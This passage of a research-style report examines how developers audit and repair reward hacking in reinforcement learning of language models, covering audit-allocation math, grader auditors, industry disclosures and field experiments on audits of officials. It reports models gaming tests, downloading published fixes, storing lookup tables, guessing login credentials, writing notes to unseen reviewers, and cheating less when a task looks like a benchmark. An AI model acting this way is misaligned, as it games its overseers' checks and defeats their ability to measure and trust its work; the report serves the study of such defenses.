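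Li and colleagues point out that the method leaves the cheap reward unchanged, so each GRPO step still reinforces hacks. The projection then removes the part of the correction that directly opposes that push. The remaining correction outweighed the push toward hacks in the digit task but not in Countdown-Code. One run of an adapted method isn't enough to tell whether better tuning would fix this, but it shows that an audit rate that works on one task may fail on another.

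## The case for auditing where hidden errors are reinforced most

When Moya and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested projected correction on language models, every weak pass had the same chance of being audited. But GRPO reinforces some hacks more than others, because it scores each output against the rest of its group. A hack is reinforced much more when the other outputs in its group fail than when they are also weak passes. Developers who can run only a few audits could therefore use them on the hacks that would otherwise be reinforced most.

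### How the push depends on the group

Suppose that $k$ of the $K$ outputs in a group are weak passes and the rest are ordinary failures. The mean reward is $b+(a-b)k/K$, so each weak pass scores $(a-b)(K-k)/K$ above the mean. The group's standard deviation is $(a-b)\sqrt{k(K-k)/(K(K-1))}$. In versions of GRPO that divide by it, an uncaught hack has an advantage of

$$A_k=\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

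The rewards $a$ and $b$ cancel, leaving only the number of passes. For groups of 16 outputs, the formula gives:

| Weak passes $k$ | Advantage of each | Total over all weak passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A hack that is the only pass in its group gets almost seven times as much reinforcement as a hack in a group with 11 other passes. Four hacks in one group get the same total reinforcement as twelve in another, but checking the four takes a third as many labels.

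The pattern is the same but weaker without the division by the standard deviation. With the LeetCode rewards, the advantages at 1, 4 and 12 passes are then 2.81, 2.25 and 0.75.

### The value of a label

Li and colleagues combine these pushes into a single number, the *hack mass*:

$$J=\sum_{\text{groups}}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in H}A_i,$$

where $H$ is the set of hacks in a group and the advantages already include the effect of any audits. If $J$ is positive, the hacks' own advantages favor more hacking on balance, and if it is negative, they favor less. Calculating $J$ requires true labels for every weak pass, which the researchers had because their trusted check was cheap enough to run on every output.

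The value of a label is the amount by which it lowers $J$. If $\mu_k^0$ is the average contribution to $J$ of a group with $k$ weak passes when nobody audits it, and $\mu_k^1$ is its average contribution when auditors check all $k$, then each label is worth

$$d_k=\frac{\mu_k^0-\mu_k^1}{k}.$$

A simple case is one where a group's weak passes are either all hacks, with probability $\rho_k$, or all correct. Under the reflected penalty, auditing an all-hack group turns each hack's advantage from $+A_k$ into $-A_k$, so

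$$d_k=\frac{2\rho_k A_k}{K}.$$

If the passes are certain to be hacks, a label is worth 0.47 in a group with 1 pass, 0.21 with 4 and 0.07 with 12. In a group of 16 hacks, a label is worth nothing, because the audit would give all 16 the same lower reward and leave their advantages at zero.

### The low-pass rule

Low-pass auditing applies this reasoning to each batch:

1. Count the weak passes in each group, and set aside groups that have none.
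2. Multiply the total number of weak passes by the audit rate $p$ to get the budget of labels.
3. Sort the groups from fewest to most weak passes, breaking ties at random.
4. Going down the list, audit every weak pass in each group until the next group would exceed the budget.
5. Audit that next group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of weak passes, and then stop.
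6. Give every caught hack the same reward $c$.

The fifth step makes the average number of labels exactly equal to the budget and turns the choice of groups into a *fractional knapsack* problem. In this problem, someone fills a bag that holds a limited weight with goods like rice and spices, which they can take in any quantity. The best approach is to take as much as possible of whatever is worth most per kilogram, then move on to the next best.

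Here the capacity is the budget $B$, and an audit with probability 1/3 counts as taking a third of a group. If $y_g$ is the average number of labels spent on group $g$, and $k_g$ is its number of weak passes, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J]=J_0-\sum_g y_g\,d_{k_g},\qquad 0\le y_g\le k_g,\qquad \sum_g y_g\le B,$$

where $J_0$ is the average hack mass without audits. Moving a label to a group where labels are worth more always lowers the average $J$. If $d_k$ falls as $k$ rises, sorting the groups by pass count also sorts them by value per label, so the low-pass rule gives the best solution.

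### A batch of four groups

Suppose four groups of 16 outputs each have 2, 4, 6 and 12 weak passes, all of them hacks. An audit rate of 1/3 allows 8 labels for the 24 weak passes.

| Group | Weak passes | Advantage of each | Contribution to $J$ | Value per label | Average labels spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 2 |
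| D | 12 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0 |

Groups A and B use 6 labels. The remaining 2 aren't enough for group C, so auditors check it with probability 2/6. Without audits, $J$ is 1.63. The audits lower it by

$$2\times0.320+4\times0.210+2\times0.156\approx1.79,$$

which leaves an average $J$ of −0.16. Giving each group a one-in-three chance of an audit would cost the same and leave $J$ at 0.54. Spending the whole budget on group D would leave it at 1.07.

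Now suppose the four passes in group B are correct. The rule still uses half of its 8 labels there, because it depends only on pass counts, and $J$ is 0.26. An auditor who knew to skip group B could use the same 8 labels to check all of groups A and C and bring $J$ down to −0.37.

### When the rule is optimal

Li and colleagues prove that low-pass auditing achieves the lowest average $J$ of any scheme that audits whole groups, chooses them by pass count alone, and gives every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that the value of a label never rises with $k$ and that the mix of hacks and correct answers in a group is random once the pass count is known. It covers only a single update.

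The condition on value can still hold when hacks are somewhat more common in groups with many passes. In the simple all-or-nothing case, a label in a 12-pass group is worth more than one in a 4-pass group only if the 12-pass group is more than three times as likely to consist of hacks. If the values differ from a decreasing sequence by at most $\gamma$, the rule's average $J$ is at most $2B\gamma$ above the optimum.

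Real groups often mix hacks with correct answers, so the researchers checked the rule on 72 sets of about 1,000 prompts from their two environments. They scored each set by $J$ and by a second measure that also counts the push on correct answers. The rule was optimal within its class in 123 of the 144 cases and within 0.0005 of the optimum in the other 21.

But conditions can change during training. In some LeetCode runs, where a caught hack received only the ordinary failure reward, hacking spread. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than eight chosen at random.

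The proof covers only schemes that use pass counts to choose what to audit. A scheme that used the content of the outputs might identify a rewritten target and audit it directly, and the proof doesn't rule out that this would work better. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, whose work the researchers discuss, favor groups with more passes, but they want to estimate the true training signal precisely for a fixed set of outputs, whereas low-pass auditing is meant to change what the policy learns.

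Low-pass auditing also gives up the main benefit of a random sample, because groups like D in the example have no chance of an audit. A hack that occurs only in such groups would go unnoticed, at least until those groups came within the budget.

### Does hack mass predict training?

Lowering $J$ is useful only if it leads to less hacking. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues calculated $J$ at the start of 39 training runs, using the audit scheme planned for each. They predicted that hacking would fall below 2% of outputs if $J$ was negative and stay at 10% or more if it was positive. Of the 39 predictions, 33 were right, including 13 of the 16 that they had recorded in advance. The runs came from only two environments and used related audit schemes, and the researchers didn't compare $J$ with a simpler predictor.

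The sign of $J$ was more informative than its size. The researchers tried a more flexible rule that could audit part of a group and used earlier audits to estimate how many labels to spend in each group. This rule kept $J$ lower than the low-pass rule did throughout training, but 48% of outputs in the last ten steps were hacks, compared with 31% under the low-pass rule.

One possible reason is noise. If auditors check only part of a group that contains several similar hacks, chance determines which ones are penalized, while near-copies keep their full reward. Auditing the whole group avoids this. The researchers found the effect was large within a single update but couldn't establish that it explained the final result.

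### Predicting what a label would change

The low-pass rule wasted labels on group B because pass counts don't reveal which groups contain errors. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, propose a measure of how much a label would change. Their *corrective advantage gap* is

$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2,$$

the distance between a group's advantages under the true labels, $A$, and under the cheap ones, $\tilde A$. If all of a group's cheap labels are correct, the gap is zero.

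Li and colleagues tested this criterion in Countdown-Code by giving the selection rule the true labels. In one run, the rule matched low-pass auditing on hacking and correctness with 648 labels instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups with no gap. A developer can't do this, since the rule uses the true labels to decide which labels to collect. But the result suggests that a good prediction of the gap could save many labels.

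Wang and colleagues developed such a prediction for a different problem, in which the cheap feedback is a majority vote among the model's own eight answers to a question. Suppose five answers agree on a wrong number. If the other three are also wrong, the true rewards are all equal, so the group should have had no effect on training, and the gap is 2.8. If the other three are correct, every advantage has the wrong sign and the gap is 5.7. Labels are therefore most valuable where the model often finds the right answer but the majority vote is wrong.

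The CARE method uses two small classifiers that take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how far the answers agree. One estimates whether the majority answer is right. For the doubtful questions, the other estimates how many of the minority answers are correct, which determines the gap. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable, gets labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the remaining questions from training.

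With labels for 20% of questions, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.6% when every question had a label. When the labeled 20% was chosen at random, the average was 35.5%, slightly worse than the 36.5% from majority votes alone.

Better targeting explains only part of CARE's lead, because the random baseline kept the majority vote on every unlabeled question. When the researchers chose labels by the true gap but kept the majority vote on all the other questions, the average was 39.5%. Dropping bad votes therefore seems to matter about as much as choosing the right questions to label.

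CARE targets label errors in general, not just hacks. A majority vote can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones, so a new label may give an output the reward it deserved.

### Looking for disagreement

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also targets label errors, but in a fixed set of preference data. GPT-4o first chooses the better response in every pair, and a reward model learns from those choices. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model favors the response GPT-4o chose. Near the bottom of the ranking, the reward model scores the two responses about equally or favors the other one, so GPT-4o's choice doesn't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. People relabel pairs from this region, except those where the reward model disagrees most strongly with GPT-4o. For those pairs, the method reverses GPT-4o's choice automatically. The researchers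 then train a new reward model and repeat the process.

On a dataset of conversations, the reward model's agreement with human preferences rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with labels for 7%. On the conversations, each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one, and on the summaries, 5.3 times as much.

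These gains depended on how Xu and colleagues used the labels as well as where they placed them. They repeated each human label several times in the training data and left out many doubtful pairs that nobody had relabeled. Without those two steps, accuracy on the conversations rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% with them.

This criterion misses consistent errors, just as agreement between raters does when they share a bias, because the reward model learns the errors from GPT-4o and ranks the affected pairs near the top. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a few of the top-ranked pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the data. In reinforcement learning, a hack that reliably fools the judge would probably look just as trustworthy, so this criterion is better suited to scattered mistakes.

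### Uncertain and difficult questions

Labels can also make learning faster. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats choosing which examples to label as a separate line of research and covers PivotTrace, a method from *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026). PivotTrace looks for points where a model switches from one line of reasoning to another. The model tends to keep referring back to these points, so they appear as peaks in its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. Answers with more peaks are usually less accurate.

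PivotTrace sends questions with many peaks to human annotators and uses the model's majority vote to grade those with a moderate number. It discards questions with few peaks because the model can probably answer them already. It sets the boundaries between these groups from the model's accuracy on 100 labeled questions. The method therefore addresses both unreliable labels and learning speed.

A four-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with labels for 29.3% of them, averaged 49.5% on mathematics benchmarks. Training on the full set with every label gave 49.2%. The reduction in labels and training time matters more than the small difference in scores. The model passed 49.2% after 160 steps instead of 440. In a separate comparison, a model trained with labels for the 4,136 questions with the most peaks scored 48.9%, while one trained with labels for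 8,272 random questions scored 47.7%.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, target learning speed alone. They trained models with GRPO on only 10% of the available prompts and compared different ways of choosing them. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Easiest prompts | Random prompts | Hardest prompts |
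|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

The model soon stops learning from easy prompts, because when every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero. For Qwen3-4B, only 4% of training steps on the easiest prompts had any variation in reward, compared with 34% on the hardest. Hard prompts outperformed random ones by 1 to 5 points, a much smaller margin than they had over easy ones. Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by grading the model's answers, so their method needs the correct answer to every prompt before it can select any.

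Prompts can also be too hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that prompts of medium difficulty worked best for all three models, while training only on hard prompts lowered average scores by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. GRPO learns as little from a prompt the model never solves as from one it always solves. A model may still sometimes solve the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, which would help reconcile the two studies.

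When only one of 16 outputs passes the check on a hard prompt, it gets an advantage of 3.75, whether it is the model's first correct solution or its first hack. If the check has a loophole, a developer who selects hard prompts to speed up learning may therefore also be selecting the groups in which an uncaught hack is reinforced most.

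## The case for using audits to repair the reward, not to penalise the policy

When an audit reveals a loophole in a check, the developer can lower the reward of the output that exploited it, or close the loophole so that no later output can exploit it. Supporters of repair would use scarce expert time to find and close loopholes, and leave any penalties during training to an automatic grader that reads every output.

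Scale is one reason to divide the work this way. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two language models as agents, which work through long tasks using tools such as a command line. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, and the average attempt was at least 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, about the length of a novel. To audit 1% of the attempts, experts would have to read the equivalent of about 250 novels per step.

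Repairing the reward takes effort once, and the repair then applies to every later output. It can also correct errors that penalties can't. Auditors who check only weak passes never see correct answers that the tests reject, but repairing the tests can fix those errors too.

The other reason is that penalties can make audits a less reliable measure of how common hacks are. If audits lower the rewards of the hacks they catch, training favors hacks that the auditors miss, and the audit results start to look better than they should. A check that has no effect on the reward doesn't create this pressure, so developers can keep using it for measurement.

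### Screening tasks before training

In many of Xiaomi's tasks, the model has to fix a bug in an old version of a real program, and a recurring hack was to look up the published fix. In one case, when asked to repair an old copy of Matplotlib, a plotting library, the model downloaded the latest version and read the corrected file.

Xiaomi looked for faults in the tests by having a coding agent try each programming task four times. An auditing agent judged each attempt against the task's specification and compared its verdict with the reward. A passing attempt that looked wrong suggested the tests were too loose, and a failing one that looked correct suggested they were too strict. The developers deleted leftover build files and all later version history, and blocked network access, to prevent leaks.

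Xiaomi's developers then had a *hack agent* search the environments (the tasks together with their files, tools and graders) for ways to cheat. It found many that the developers hadn't seen in training, and more after they repaired those. They repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

During training, the developers regularly audited records of the model's attempts and used what they found to make further repairs. These audits didn't change any rewards. For most programming tasks, a separate language-model grader compared all the attempts at a task and could run extra tests. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero, the same as for a failure, before advantages were calculated. All grading, including judgments of quality, cost about an eighth of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on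 reinforcement learning for the larger model.

Logged hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models. Xiaomi used these measures together, so the figure doesn't show how much the repairs contributed. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes another model for command-line work, combines repairs with a milder response to confirmed hacks. The developers drop the hacked attempts from training, so those attempts don't push the policy in either direction.

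### Auditing throughout a run

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe audits of a model that they trained to work in teams of up to nine agents. They had checked the environments before training, but many types of fault came to light only in the policy's own work. Every one to three days they therefore audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. Each round had four kinds of check:

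- They looked for records that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results or an infinite reward.
- They counted the sessions that had crashed because of faults in the environment or the infrastructure.
- They searched the agents' actions and the tools' outputs for warning signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files or download code from a hosting site.
- They looked for clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, and rebuilt the work submitted in the three best sessions from each environment to see what it really did.

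The last check covers at most 441 sessions per round, or between 0.4% and 4% of the total. Like low-pass auditing, it directs the closest scrutiny to outputs that training is likely to reinforce strongly. Zarov and colleagues confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it, and made 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments. The main faults were:

| Fault | Example | Repair | Environments |
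|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback listed the names of hidden tests | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | No answer could pass | Fix or drop the task | 34 |
| Constant answers | Printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score | Give credit only for doing better than chance | 16 |
| Delegated work | A server supposedly written in Rust started one written in Python | Inspect the source code and the build before running the program | 15 |
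| Recoverable solutions | The version history contained the fix | Remove later history and restrict the network | 14 |
| Lookup tables | A compiler contained stored outputs for the public test programs | Generate new test programs | 2 |

When the researchers closed one loophole, the policy often switched to another. After they removed the later version history from a set of programming tasks called OpenSWE, the policy instead downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

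The compiler in the table got past an earlier repair. To catch stored answers, the environment also tested compilers on copies of the public programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran the public programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a lookup table, and ignored variable names and spacing when matching programs. The lookup table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Deeper changes to the programs made the lookup table fail 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues consider only freshly generated programs a complete fix. A repair therefore protects later outputs only if it removes what the hack depends on, such as the chance to see the test programs in advance.

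Some faults can't be repaired this way. In a cricket-betting environment, the agents won 61.8% of their bets when the market odds implied 57.5%, probably because the model remembered some results from its earlier training. Developers can't remove those memories by changing the environment.

Even so, repeated repairs can block most known ways of gaming the reward. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a project in which one agent attacked the graders and another fixed them. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the repairs cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

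### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Sometimes developers find a fault after the policy has learned to exploit it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that hadn't learned these habits.

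By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings, and reinstated those only after fixing them. But some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

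Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports on cheating throughout a training run. Anthropic had an older model check a sample of attempts from every training step. In a large family of programming environments, about 0.06% of attempts cheated and were rewarded, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. Unsuccessful cheating was far more common, and on a partly different set of environments the older model flagged about 20% of attempts. Rewarded cheating may therefore be rare more because the environments are well defended than because the policy no longer tries to cheat.

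The results were worse for tasks where the model operates a graphical desktop. Early in the run, a manual review found that some tasks opened on a login screen without providing a password, and that training was rewarding the model for guessing one. In a later test on environments without this fault, the model tried to guess credentials every time it encountered a login screen. Anthropic then audited all of its desktop environments and temporarily removed about half of them because they rewarded hacking or had accessible loopholes.

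Anthropic had tested these environments for loopholes before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks. It also hadn't rechecked old environments when its methods improved. As the policy becomes more capable, a clean result from a hack agent like Xiaomi's can go out of date in the same way. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

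OpenAI has disclosed less detail about how it reviews training. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar response to failures that staff found while using a model internally. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

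### Keeping a check out of training

A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can reveal a hack that isn't visible in the answer. Developers try not to reward or penalize this text, because doing so could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Keeping it separate from the reward has proved difficult. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed.

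In a similar accident, OpenAI graded models' chains of thought during RL. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that this training did not make its models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

The case for keeping a check separate from training depends on how easily the policy can fool it. A policy can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning or to avoid the signs that a classifier detects. If the check is a complete test suite that the policy can't see or alter, the policy can pass only by solving the task, so using the suite in training reduces its value as a measurement much less. Most expert judgments fall somewhere between these two cases.

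### A learned auditor for every output

Xiaomi's grader is a language model that examines attempts and can run tests. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a small classifier to do a similar job. They trained one model, the Hacker, to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model without being detected. At the same time, they trained the classifier, the Auditor, to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses using the reward model's internal activations.

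They then froze the Auditor and trained an ordinary policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ controls how strict the method is. At $\gamma = 3$, the setting for programming, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 73% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps less than 1%.

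Beigi and colleagues also tried a one-time repair, in which they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits and used no Auditor. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Repaired reward model | Original reward model with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that gamed the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
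| Programs that passed held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The repair removed much of the hacking, but checking every response removed more. This is evidence against relying on a single repair. It is less informative about repeated repairs, like those of Ye and Benton, who kept retraining their judge as the policy changed.

The Auditor doesn't make ground truth unnecessary either. With it, the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the model had before reinforcement learning. Because the Auditor is frozen, it can't learn about hacks that appear later. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy was less effective against test gaming, reducing it from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on test gaming reduced it to 19.6%. The method also isn't designed to correct faults in the preference data, such as raters favouring answers that agree with them.

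### Hacks missing from the log

Xiaomi's 2% counts only the hacks that its grader confirmed. If the grader detects a share $s$ of all hacks and never flags an honest attempt, the true share of hacks is the logged share divided by $s$. A logged share of 2% then implies a true share of about 2.2% if the grader detects nine hacks in ten, but 20% if it detects one in ten.

Training can widen this gap because it discourages the hacks the grader detects while rewarding those it misses. Suppose 5% of outputs are hacks the grader detects and 1% are hacks it misses. If training changes these shares to 1% and 15%, the logged rate of hacking falls by four fifths while the true rate rises from 6% to 16%.

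Some evidence suggests that Xiaomi's screening had gaps. When Zarov and colleagues used MiMo coding tasks in their own training, they found that 519 of the 2,698 tasks still had the finished solution in the main branch of the code. Xiaomi may have trained on different versions of the tasks, so the finding doesn't refute the 2% figure. But Xiaomi's procedure was meant to remove simple leaks of this kind.

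A separate set of test environments can't settle the question, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts in environments designed to tempt models into cheating. In one environment, adding a line that identified it as part of a behavior benchmark cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 did exploit a weak grader on an ordinary programming task. peralice describes these results as tentative and, like Anthropic's reviewers, at first mistook some of the graders' warnings for bugs.

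A better test is to have experts judge a random sample of the training outputs that the grader accepted. If they find no hacks in 300 outputs, developers can be 95% confident that hacks make up less than about 1% of accepted outputs, assuming the experts recognize every hack they see. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no hacks.

Developers can combine random sampling with repairs. A random sample can reveal a hack that nobody was looking for and show roughly how common it is. Developers can then search the logs for similar cases, close the loophole, and draw a new sample to find out whether hacking has fallen or just changed form. Zarov and colleagues were already prepared to inspect 441 top-scoring sessions closely, so checking 300 random sessions per round would take fewer close inspections.

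Developers could also use the random audits to compute IPW penalties for hacks that nobody has yet prevented. Training would then reward any hack that the experts tend to miss, so developers would need to reserve some audits for measurement, preferably with different experts or a more thorough check.

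## Whether people respond to the certainty or the severity of audits

In Becker's model, a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine deters risk-neutral people as much as a 50% chance of a $100 fine. Real people may respond differently to the two threats. The closest evidence comes from three field experiments on audits of village officials, taxpayers and pollution inspectors. A larger body of research on crime compares the effect of the chance of punishment with that of its severity.

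### Warning officials and taxpayers

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with money from a national program. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken selected 283 of the villages at random by subdistrict, and officials there learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, and Olken compared the road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost in honest construction.

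About 27.7% of road spending was missing in the villages with the usual audit rate, compared with 19.2% in those that expected to be audited for certain. The size of the effect is uncertain, since one way of analyzing the data put it at 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.5. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts, every analysis gave a reduction of about 9 points.

Most of these villages had their only audit after the engineers had finished measuring. The few that also had an audit during construction showed no larger reduction, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a half or a quarter of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for less.

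Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, probably because officials could still escape punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and rarely gave prosecutors enough to act on. Officials had more reason to fear embarrassment than prosecution, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. In audited villages where the head faced an election within two years, only an estimated 6% of spending was missing. This suggests that audits work better when officials have more to lose, although Olken didn't randomize election dates.

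Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check for. They may have replaced one way of profiting from the project with another, much as Zarov and colleagues' policy switched loopholes after a repair.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish experiment that separated the effect of having been audited from that of expecting an audit. The experiment covered more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half. The following year, it sent warning letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. It told some recipients that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

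Past audits and warning letters both led people to report more income, and the letters that said an audit was certain had the larger effect. The increase was all in income that taxpayers reported themselves, since there was almost no evasion to deter on income that employers or banks had already reported.

### Checking the checkers in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditors, whose job is closer to a rater's. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than the measurements cost to take.

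Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, but few people checked their work, and the severe penalty evidently did not keep them honest. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

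- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the work.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better auditors.

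The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though the estimate is roughly half as large if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if reports were accurate. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. More reliable detection therefore worked alongside penalties that were already severe.

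Because the experiment made all four changes at once, it can't show how much the random re-checks achieved. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change could have failed alone. An auditor who expects re-checks still has a reason to be lenient if the plants decide who gets hired next year. Without re-checks, an auditor can accept higher pay without reporting more honestly.

Limited evidence suggests that individual parts of the treatment mattered. When accuracy pay began, pollution readings in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for trends. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at control plants, where they had previously had no reason to expect checks. Neither comparison was randomized, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence on re-checks tentative.

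A developer who re-checks 20% of a rater's judgments therefore shouldn't expect an 80% drop in false approvals. Much may depend on who selects and pays the rater. If a product team that wants high scores chooses the labeling vendor, the vendor has a reason to be generous, which re-checks have to overcome. A separate team could assign the work and pay for accuracy, as in Gujarat.

Olken found a similar problem with comment forms that let villagers report on the road project anonymously. Missing spending fell by an estimated 5 to 9 points when schools distributed the forms. It didn't fall when neighborhood heads affiliated with the village government distributed them, and the comments on those forms were more favorable.

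Incentives can also fix fewer problems with raters than they could with the auditors in Gujarat, who knew how to take a reading but often made one up. A rater fooled by a convincing hack needs more time or better tools, and a bonus for accuracy doesn't directly provide either.

### Evidence from crime

None of the three experiments randomly varied the size of the penalty, so they show that detection matters without showing that it matters more than severity. Research on crime addresses the comparison, though mostly without randomization. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, singles out five studies as convincing evidence on the threat of imprisonment:

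| Threat | Response |
|---|---|
| Imminent jail for not paying court-ordered fines | Much higher payment, even when the jail term was short |
| 25 years or more for a third serious offense in California | About 20% fewer arrests among people with two such convictions |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | No detectable drop in offending |
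| Adult courts at the age of majority across US states | Young men saw a higher risk of jail, but there was no convincing change in their behavior |

Nagin concludes that short prison sentences can deter crime, but that making a long sentence longer adds little. The evidence that policing deters crime is more consistent. In one randomized experiment, doubling patrols in high-crime places reduced calls about crime by 6–13%. During terrorism alerts in Washington, police presence around the National Mall rose by about half, and crime fell.

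Nagin argues from such results that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) takes the same position, but it summarizes an earlier review by Nagin and so isn't independent support. In a 2024 review, Tyler ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last.

These findings don't apply directly to audits. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible, which leads people to pass up opportunities they would otherwise take. There is much less evidence that faster responses or better investigations deter anyone. An audit, like an investigation, happens after the fact, so the Indonesian and Danish results are more relevant here than those on patrols.

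### Why certainty might matter more

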